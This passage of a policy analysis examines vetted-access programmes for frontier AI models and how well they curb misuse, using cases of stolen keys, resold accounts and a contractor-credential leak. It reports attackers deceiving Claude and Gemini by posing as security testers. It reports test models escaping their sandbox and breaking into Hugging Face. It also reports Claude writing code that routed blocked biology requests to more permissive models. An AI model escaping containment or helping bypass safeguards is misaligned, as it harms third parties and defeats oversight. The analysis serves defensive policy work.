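Anthropic could help separate these explanations by publishing the number of blocked and successful attempts per million requests for each model. It could also have testers imitate attacks from approved accounts without warning the staff who monitor those accounts. For Mythos, the small number of users could explain the clean record on its own. For Fable, Zhipu's retreat suggests that the safeguards helped, but nine weeks is a short time to judge from.

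### A contractor's credentials

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and made it available only to its Project Glasswing partners. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group used this person's credentials and located the model with the help of details from a data breach at another company. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

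The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the group, which met on the chat service Discord, described itself as curious. SiliconANGLE adds that the group avoided offensive tasks, reportedly to escape detection. If that is true, monitoring discouraged the most dangerous uses even among people who had got past the access controls, but it also means the group could keep using the model as long as it behaved like an ordinary customer. These details come mainly from one anonymous source, although Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration.

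Some security professionals thought a leak was inevitable. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, quotes David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. If each person had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak among 3,000 people would be 95 per cent. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access. The Discord group's success doesn't show this, because the group had an insider's credentials, though defenders may be wise to assume it.

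The arithmetic is sound, but the group behind this leak got in through a contractor, not a partner, on the day of the announcement. Inviting fewer companies would probably not have stopped it. A. Q. Khan also worked for a contractor of the company whose centrifuge designs he took. So a developer estimating T, the number of people admitted, should count its own staff, contractors and outside testers as well as its customers.

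The group had to guess the model's web address, which suggests that the contractor's credentials gave access to more than its employees had been shown. A developer can easily reduce this risk by limiting each set of credentials to the models the contractor is paid to test.

### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Criminals more often get access by stealing it from paying customers. Anthropic says a thief can sell the stolen keys, run attacks at the customer's expense, and make the activity look like the customer's own. In one case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an AI key during a break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys mixed his requests with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic says the thieves in the ShinyHunters and GTG-50020 cases took the keys from its customers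 and never broke into its own systems.

A stolen key would be most useful to an attacker if it belonged to a vetted penetration tester, because the model would refuse less and requests for exploits would look normal on that account. A key from a shop's customer-service system would give the attacker neither advantage. Developers therefore have reason to watch vetted accounts more closely than ordinary ones, even if they trust the account holders more.

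Thieves can also take over a session after the owner has logged in. Chavanne (2026), in *Der Schwarzmarkt für KI-Zugänge floriert*, reports that the identity-security company Okta analysed stolen data from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta found several dozen API keys and thousands of valid session tokens, which keep a user logged in. A thief with a token can skip both the login page and any second security check. According to Okta, criminals give away such data to advertise paid subscriptions, so the paid collections are presumably larger. But many of the Google, Microsoft and Amazon tokens were for general accounts rather than AI services, so the token count overstates the number of stolen AI accounts.

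The rules for vetted users do not fully protect against session theft. A physical security key protects the login, but not a session already open on an infected computer. OpenAI's default restriction of GPT-6 Cyber to programs on listed network addresses is more useful here, because a stolen API key will not work from the thief's own network. Sessions that expire quickly would also help. In August 2026, Anthropic began locking out users whose sessions malware had stolen, according to *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026).

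Much of this access is resold. Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising access to AI models on underground forums and messaging platforms, some at discounts of 70 to 90 per cent. One of them, Poison Claude, got its access by exploiting a cloud provider's free credits for new customers. A badly configured interface let the researchers observe almost 900 active users. The service advertised several versions of Opus and Sonnet (The Hacker News, *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access*, 2026).

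Many of these customers may only want a cheaper subscription, or live in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, so we can't assume that all 900 users are attackers. Some buyers clearly intend harm. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that stolen keys power an autonomous hacking tool that criminals sell on their forums. Buyers also get robbed. One group that Anthropic tracked sold "Claude" access that secretly used a different model, then stole its customers' real Claude credentials and sold them to other resellers.

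### An attack on the suppliers of a restricted model

Criminals have also tried to reach restricted models through companies that have access to them. A Russian-speaking, profit-seeking actor that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 had previously attacked hotel booking and financial platforms. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing the vendor's keys to several developers' models. It used similar methods to attack about thirty AI companies in roughly four days.

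GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. According to Anthropic, all of them failed. That is encouraging, though a developer can report only the attempts it knows about. The attempts still led to new victims, because the criminal got the vendor's ordinary keys, which gave free use of weaker models, and used them to continue attacking the vendor and others.

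The Discord group and GTG-50020 both targeted companies that work with the developer rather than the developer itself. These vendors often need early or broad access to do their jobs, but may have fewer security staff than the developer. A developer that requires background checks and managed devices from its most trusted customers should require at least as much from the vendors that test its models.

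### Attackers who claim to be testers

Some attackers don't need a stolen account because they lie to the model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers, probably working for the Chinese state, who targeted about thirty organisations and broke into a few. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security company and was doing defensive testing. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Claude carried out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign.

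Attackers have also used this trick on Google's Gemini models. In November 2025, Google reported that they had posed as cybersecurity researchers, or as students in a hacking competition, to get blocked information. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a later case in which a group told Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be auditing a device.

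Lying this way is easy when the model has only the text to go on. Vetted access should make such lies less useful, because once real testers have another route, a developer can train its ordinary models to ignore unsupported claims of authorisation. This harms honest people who do not qualify for vetted access, because a student who really is practising for a competition sounds just like the attackers who pretended to be one.

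Determined attackers can also lie on the application form, or tell the truth and still be dangerous. One of the Changsha hackers had interned at a security company, which would have looked good on an application. GTG-50020 got around identity checks by having victims of its phishing sites complete real ones for other online services, then taking over the verified sessions. A passport and a live selfie show that a real person took part in the check, but not that the same person is using the account a month later.

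### Harm without a human misuser

In July 2026, AI models broke into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to attack the company. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. The models used a previously unknown flaw to escape the test environment and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for help with the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller cases in which Claude models entered real systems during tests without cyber safeguards. Preventing this kind of harm depends on containing the model rather than vetting its users.

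### What blocked biologists did

Anthropic's biology cases show most clearly where blocked users go. One researcher, in a region Anthropic does not serve, was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early, but it could also help somebody make one. Because classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, the researcher used Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class, and exchanged thousands of messages with them over several weeks.

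Anthropic estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. If so, the safeguards reduced the harm the model could contribute to, even though they did not stop the researcher. In the formula for a channel's net effect, this kind of displacement lowers the average harm per misuser but leaves the number of misusers (N) unchanged.

How much blocking users reduces harm depends on the gap between the model they lose and the one they switch to. Suppose 100 people would each cause 10 units of harm with a strong model, for a total of 1,000. The developer blocks them, 20 give up, and 80 switch to a weaker model and cause 2 units each. Total harm falls to 160. If the weaker model later improves until each user causes 9 units, the total rises to 720, even though the strong model's safeguards are as good as before. A developer that strengthens the safeguards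 on its newest model but not on its older ones is relying on the older models remaining too weak to cause much harm.

In another case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic offers no service. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The platform's developer then changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, so users did not have to find an alternative themselves. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

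The remaining cases involved no displacement, because the classifiers let the work through. In about an hour, a reseller's customer had Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The project aimed to weaken a virus by removing a gene, but the same knowledge could help preserve or strengthen the gene's effect. Two other researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, mostly with medical aims. Anthropic had built the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, so they let most of this work through by design.

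Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. In a separate search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The cases are evidence that people will go to some trouble to use restricted models for ambiguous research, but not that anyone was building a weapon.

### The case for trusted-user programmes

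Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". Its main argument is good. A toxin project can lead to a painkiller or a poison, and a classifier that processes only the requests may be unable to distinguish the two. A developer that also knows the user's employer, past work and safety procedures can judge better.

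Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, because a vetted programme would let it sell biology capabilities that it now has to block. The conclusion also favours companies that keep their models on their own servers over those that publish them. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but outsiders can hardly check the cases, which come from Anthropic's own investigators, who withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

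The cases also show that vetting can reveal little about intent. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional context. Anthropic also points out that most scientists in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A background check or interview would have shown one of these scientists to be honest. To exclude such people, a developer would have to judge the institution and what it does with the results.

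Many of the people in these cases were already banned because of where they were, and had got in through resellers or disguised connections. A trusted-user programme would not have stopped them as long as ordinary accounts gave the same help. It would mainly let the developer tighten the safeguards on ordinary accounts without cutting off honest biologists. The tighter safeguards would then exclude such users, but only if the developer could also keep resellers out. In its closing remarks, Anthropic asks for both trusted access and filters for the most dangerous content, which is easier to defend than its claim about the only safe way.

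### Open-weight models and underground services

Blocked users can also turn to open-weight models, which refuse less than the leading closed ones. In Anthropic's report, a Chinese military researcher ran a model on his institution's network alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences.

He also used Claude, even though using a closed model from a banned country means hiding one's location and risking the loss of an account in the middle of a project. People who accept this presumably think the closed model is enough better to be worth the trouble. But attackers who are satisfied with an open-weight model never appear in Anthropic's records, so its cases may make closed models look more important to attackers than they are.

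The gap can also shrink because rivals copy closed models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another's answers. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba collected more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. It also says that a distilled model can gain dangerous biology or hacking skills even if the copied exchanges contain little about either, and that the original model's safeguards do not carry over. Zhipu's attempt to copy hacking skills is especially relevant because the company made GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that Hugging Face used during the July break-in. If Zhipu also releases the weights of later models, anyone could download a model with any skills it copied.

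Anthropic is accusing its competitors, so its account needs outside support. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* notes that American security agencies made a similar accusation against Chinese AI companies in the same week. Neither accusation shows how much distillation has helped attackers, as opposed to the companies that did the copying.

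Blocked users can also turn to underground AI services, but many of these depend on the same commercial models. In February 2026, Google reported that Xanthorox, a service sold as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. According to Okta, some resellers advertise a leading model and deliver a cheaper, weaker one. Sophos, a security company, collected advertisements for AI hacking tools in 2026 but did not confirm that the tools could do what the sellers promised, and several were open source. The number of services for sale is therefore a poor measure of how much new capability criminals can buy. Where a service runs on a commercial model, the model's developer can still weaken the service by fixing the jailbreak or closing the accounts.

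A developer cannot control how an attacker uses a model on the attacker's own computer, and may never learn about the attack. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The criminals had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented the attack. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped and did not believe it was Gemini, but did not name the model. If the criminals ran an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company has a record of their requests. When a developer bans fewer hackers than the year before, some may have moved to a supplier that keeps no records.

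## Measuring the effect and deciding whether to widen or close the channel

A developer may ban fewer hackers because of displacement, because fewer people are misusing its models, or because its monitors are missing more of those who do. Crediting a legal channel with the fall requires telling these explanations apart. The figures that are easiest to collect (participation, payouts and flaws found) are little help with this.

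### Why activity does not show reduced misuse

Participation figures include people who would never have broken the law and offenders who join but keep offending. An extortionist who collects bounties from his own victims, as one in Anthropic's records claimed to have done, counts as a participant and adds to total payouts. Payouts also rise whenever a company raises its rewards.

The number of flaws found is a closer measure of harm, but attackers use only a few of the flaws that exist. According to CyberScoop, customers used Anthropic's code scanner, Claude Security, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The security company Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026) reports that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, and puts the exploitation rate at 0.8 per cent of disclosures. If that rate applied to the 2,100 patched flaws, attackers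 would have exploited about 17 of them without the repairs. The true figure for customers' private code could be quite different, and a count of repairs cannot show what it is.

Many flaws also stay open after somebody finds them. Organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). But in the third quarter of 2026, attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). In October, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its Glasswing partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

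### Better measures and their biases

**Misuse per thousand users in each tier** accounts for growth in the number of users, unlike a raw count. Its main bias is that monitors catch a larger share of misusers in some tiers than in others. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of misusers in a vetted tier and 20 per cent among ordinary users. If the developer finds 0.8 misusers per thousand in the vetted tier and 0.3 among ordinary users, the vetted tier looks worse, but the true rates are 1.0 in the vetted tier and 1.5 among ordinary users. The developer could estimate what share its monitors catch by planting imitation attacks in each tier.

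Detection also changes over time. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that finds misuse spread across many requests by customers whose conversations it does not keep, as Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (2026). According to Anthropic, the platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude had already used a zero-retention service to hide its content. As more customers join the beta, detected misuse should rise even if nobody behaves differently. If monitors used to catch half of all misusers and now catch 56 per cent, the number caught would not fall even if misuse fell by 10 per cent.

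Even the number of users is uncertain. In Anthropic's biology cases, more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller used one account, while operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts at the peak of their campaign.

**Withdrawals of access** depend heavily on how hard a developer looks for misuse. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts for the second half of 2024, and Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. Misuse may have grown, but probably not tenfold. The company had more users by then, resellers were creating fake accounts in bulk, and the later report lists breaches of the terms of service and regional rules as grounds for a ban, while the earlier one mentions only the usage policy. The share of appeals that succeeded also rose, from about 4 to about 11 per cent, so a larger share of the later bans may have been mistakes.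 Banned operators who return under new names are also counted again each time they are banned. Reporting withdrawals from vetted tiers separately, with reasons, would be more informative because the developer knows who those users are.

Underground prices for stolen accounts and jailbreaks are hard to interpret even when they are accurate. Better account security raises the price by making stolen access scarcer, while offenders switching to legal work lowers it by reducing demand. A successful channel could have both effects and leave the price unchanged.

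Other factors also affect prices. Some resellers rely on free credits, as Kirk (2026) explains in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, so a cloud provider that ended a promotion could raise the price of illicit access without deterring any criminals. Kirk also thinks it highly probable that users in China are getting around regional blocks, and their demand is unrelated to hacking. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) treats advertised prices as only indicative, because takedowns, fraud and rebranding keep changing them. The price gap between vetted and ordinary accounts for the same model, on the same forum and date, would be a better measure, because most of these factors affect both prices.

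**Time from disclosure to attack** began falling sharply before AI developers opened their channels. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average at 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means attacks typically start before a patch is out. OpenAI opened its first trusted-access programme only in February 2026, so anyone who simply compared the years before and after would wrongly attribute a much older decline to the channel. Ezra and Zhang (2026) also point out in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, an article from a venture capital firm, that attacks began to precede patches before AI agents existed.

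The answer also depends on which start and end dates are used. Rapid7 measured the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the American government's list of exploited flaws, and found a median of 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5. That interval includes the time officials take to list a flaw. The publication date has also become a less meaningful starting point. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, before the public patch.

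A more serious problem is that the average covers only flaws that attackers exploit. If attackers would exploit one flaw after 2 days and another after 60, the average is 31 days. If a legal channel gets the second flaw repaired before they exploit it, the average drops to 2 days, which looks worse even though there was one fewer attack. The share of all disclosed flaws that attackers exploit within, say, 30 days avoids this problem.

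**The share of known offenders who apply** comes closest to measuring switching, and the invitations proposed earlier for estimating d would supply it. But the police or a developer are less likely to have caught the skilled offenders who matter most, and some people apply to get a better tool. Applicants can also use another name, which would make the share look too low. The share is therefore useful mainly as a warning, because if almost no known offenders apply under any name, the channel cannot be converting many of them.

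### Study designs that could isolate the effect

A developer that opens a channel in stages can compare organisations already admitted with those still waiting. Project Glasswing grew this way. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the organisations that joined in June 2026 included power, water, healthcare and communications companies. But Anthropic chose the order, and organisations lobbied to get in, so the early participants probably differed from the later ones in security and appeal to attackers. If Anthropic had drawn lots among similar organisations, the expansion would also have been a randomised experiment.

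Researchers can compare countries to measure the effect of a drug policy or an advertising campaign, but for hacking it is better to compare software products, because an attacker in one country can use an account in a second to rob a company in a third. Anthropic now offers free, regular scans to open-source projects that ask for them, and its fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software is starting with a few pilot grants. If either scheme has more suitable applicants than places, it could draw lots for the order, then compare projects helped early with those still waiting on how quickly they repair flaws and how often attackers exploit them. This would capture attacks by anyone, including people who had never heard of the scheme. Shared code would make the effect harder to measure, since one repair can protect projects in both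 groups.

Random admission from a waiting list is a simple way to measure the channel's effect. The developer rejects applicants who fail its checks, then admits the rest in random order. After six months, it compares those admitted with those still waiting, for example on how many flaws they fixed and whether they turned to an open-weight model. This would be good evidence on whether the channel helps defenders.

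A trial comparing admitted applicants with those still waiting would be poor evidence on crime, because criminals mostly do not apply, and attackers face the same conditions whichever security firm is admitted first. Misuse by the applicants themselves is too rare to compare between groups. If one in 1,000 would misuse the access, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would have an expected total of one case among those admitted. The Geneva heroin trial could use a waiting list because its applicants were the people whose illicit drug use the clinic hoped to reduce.

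The third design compares a developer that opens a channel with one that does not. Suitable comparisons are scarce because by June 2026 OpenAI already had what Axios called a similar two-tier system to Anthropic's. The results can also be misleading if attackers move between developers. If two developers each detect 40 attackers a month and 10 then move from the first to the second, the counts become 30 and 50. The first developer appears to have done better by 20 attackers, but the total is still 80, so studies should report the sum as well as the difference.

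Even the sum leaves out attackers who run models themselves. Ezra and Zhang describe one operator whose AI agents broke into 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries through a flawed print-management server. The agents ran on a cheap open-weight model. Researchers therefore also need counts from victims and decoy servers.

### How long a study would take

Suppose a developer detects 40 incidents a month and wants to know whether a channel has reduced them by 10 per cent, to 36. It wants 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of that size, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If incidents are independent and follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of random events, the months needed on each side of the opening are

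**(1.96 + 0.84)² × (before + after) / (before − after)²**

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With 40 and 36, the formula gives 7.85 × 76 / 16, or about 37 months of data before the channel opens and 37 after.

| Fall in incidents | Months on each side, 40 incidents a month | Months on each side, 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 153 | 31 |
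| 10% | 37 | 7 |
| 20% | 9 | 2 |
| 30% | 4 | under 1 |

If a channel removed a fifth of all incidents, the effect could be detected within a year. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the time needed, so a developer with 40 incidents a month would need 37 months to detect a 10 per cent fall. Five such developers could detect it in seven or eight months by pooling their data, provided they agreed on what counts as an incident. Pooling would also stop them from mistaking a shift of misuse between their models for a fall in crime. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts, or about 69 a month. At that rate the 37 months would fall to about 21, though their selected sample is unsuitable for following a trend.

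Real studies would take longer than the table suggests. One gang can cause a dozen incidents, so the counts are not independent. If this made the variance three times the average, the 37 months would become 112. Adding a comparison group of the same size would control for trends such as the falling time to attack, but its own random variation would roughly double the original 37 months, to about 77. Few channels stay the same for that long. Anthropic redesigned its vetted access after about six months (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

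General crime figures are even less sensitive to a channel's effect. Townsend reports that Rapid7 saw AI used in 8 per cent of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true share is probably higher. But if it were 8 per cent, and a channel prevented half of those incidents, the total would fall by 4 per cent. At 40 incidents a month, confirming that fall would take 20 years of data from before the channel opened and another 20 from after.

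The experiment with software products has a similar weakness. If attackers exploit 0.8 per cent of disclosed flaws, a study would need about 5,800 flaws in each group to detect even a halving of that rate. Repair times are much easier to compare, because every repaired flaw has one.

A developer will usually have to decide before it has a reliable estimate of the effect on crime. It also should not react to a single month's count, because if incidents average 40 a month, chance alone would produce between about 28 and 52 in 19 months out of 20.

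### A procedure for deciding

1. Estimate each term of the formula for net harm, with a low and a high value.
2. Change one term at a time from low to high, and note which of them turns a benefit into a harm.
3. Choose the form of channel that gives the most control over that term.
4. Before opening, write down which results would widen, narrow or close the channel, who will check them, and when.

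The fourth step matters because the people who run a channel can nearly always find a favourable figure afterwards. But it also gives a developer a reason to detect less misuse, since the developer must close the channel when it finds some. The conditions should therefore use audits and planted attacks by outsiders as well as the developer's own counts.

### The procedure applied to cybersecurity

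The cybersecurity calculation uses the figures from the earlier worked example, with 4 per cent switching as a middle value. With these figures, the channel adds 60 units of harm. The next table shows how the result changes when one term varies and the others stay fixed. The range for switching comes from the earlier estimate by motive, and the other ranges are invented.

| Term | Low | High | Change in harm |
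|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harm that switching removes (d) | 0.1% | 7.8% | +99 to +22 |
| Share of newcomers who turn to misuse (c) | 0 | 2% | +10 to +110 |
| Share of admitted users who leak (l) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | +23 to +135 |
| Multiplier on harm per illicit actor (k) | 0.8 | 1.2 | −142 to +262 |

Only k changes the sign of the net effect. The channel's benefits offset its harms if it makes the remaining attackers about 6 per cent less harmful, and no plausible amount of switching would be enough on its own. The developer should therefore concentrate on getting flaws repaired quickly and on keeping attackers from hiding among vetted users.

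That favours wide access to tools that find and fix flaws, and narrower access to tools that write exploits. It also favours spending on repairs, which are now the slow part. Anthropic's new programme for critical infrastructure sends engineers to work on site with the defenders of systems such as power grids, and this may help a water company more than a better scanner would. A developer can open access fairly widely and then adjust it, because frequent incidents make it possible to correct mistakes and a leaked flaw can usually still be patched.

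### The procedure applied to biology

In biology, whether a legal channel lowers or raises expected harm depends on how often it leaks. Suppose vetted research would lower expected harm by 100 units a year, for instance by speeding up vaccines, and each leak would add 10,000 units on average because of a small chance of catastrophe. A programme for 200 scientists would then break even at one leak a year per 20,000 scientists. If 20 scientists could produce the same benefit, the programme would break even at one leak a year per 2,000.

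The programme could not realistically confirm a rate that low from its record of incidents. To show with 95 per cent confidence that leaks are rarer than one a year per 20,000 people, it would need about 60,000 person-years without a leak. With 200 scientists, that would take 300 years. The developer therefore has to judge the safeguards directly. If outsiders plant 59 realistic attempts at misuse and the monitors catch every one, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that they catch at least 95 per cent of attempts like those. That result may not hold for a patient insider, who may try something the testers did not think of.

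The best form is therefore a small programme that admits institutions for particular projects, ends their access when the project ends, and requires a second person to approve the most dangerous requests. Few people need such help, so keeping the programme narrow does less harm to society than it would in cybersecurity. Anthropic now has a Life Sciences Verification Program alongside its cyber programme, according to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*.

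Closing the channel would not undo a leak, since nobody can patch the human body against a new virus as they would a server, and vaccines take time. A biology channel should therefore start narrow and widen only on good evidence. The case for this caution could weaken if an open-weight model came to give the same help, because a leak from the vetted programme would then add little. In that event, the developer should estimate j again.

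The conditions below are examples. Each authority would have to choose thresholds to suit its own estimates.

| Decision | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Widen | Admitted projects repair flaws a third faster than those still waiting, and misuse per thousand users, corrected for detection, is no higher than among ordinary users | Monitors catch all 59 planted attempts, and an outside audit finds no unexplained access |
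| Narrow | Thieves use two or more vetted accounts in attacks within three months | Monitors miss a planted attempt, or an institution reports suspected misuse late |
| Close | Repairs are no faster after two years, or a leaked tool causes widespread attacks that defenders cannot patch against | One confirmed leak of a dangerous method |

A single leak in a year among 200 people in a biology channel would suggest a leak rate about a hundred times the one at which the programme breaks even. The developer should at least pause the channel to investigate, though closing it after one leak may look harsh on honest scientists. It could later reopen the channel in a safer form.

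### What providers publish and what rules require

Anthropic publishes its total number of bans, appeals and successful appeals every six months, along with reports on selected cases of misuse. Its transparency page does not split the totals by access tier or type of harm, or give the number of users, so nobody outside the company can use them to calculate a misuse rate for vetted users.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Companies that join the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

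| Rule | Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| EU Code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or violation of fundamental rights | 15 days |

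The Californian deadlines come from the text of the law as published on Counsel Stack. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the two-day and fifteen-day European deadlines, and the law firm BCLP gives the five-day one.

These rules should alert officials to rare disasters, but they will provide little evidence about whether a channel works. California's law mainly covers catastrophic risk, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An ordinary case of extortion using a stolen vetted account would probably fall far below that threshold. The law also exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary, but the data will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers could not link an incident to a particular company's channel.

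The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that Europe's Code of Practice leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident, so two companies could treat the same event differently. The Code does commit companies to monitor their models after release and, where necessary, to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, according to the text in Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*. Those summaries could include figures on vetted access, but the commitments do not specifically require them. The European Commission could get such figures by using its powers to demand information from developers, which were due to start on August 2, 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

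A short table every three months would fill most of the gap. For each tier, the developer would give:

- the number of applicants, people admitted and active users
- withdrawals of access, by reason, and successful appeals
- confirmed misuse, separating account holders from thieves who stole their accounts
- the share of planted attacks that monitors caught
- any change in what the monitors cover or what counts as misuse

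A careful developer would need most of this information for its own decisions. Results of planted attacks could show criminals where monitoring is weak, so a developer might reasonably give those to an independent auditor and publish only whether it met its target. The number of people it admitted and later removed is of little use to an attacker, so the developer has no comparable reason to keep it secret.
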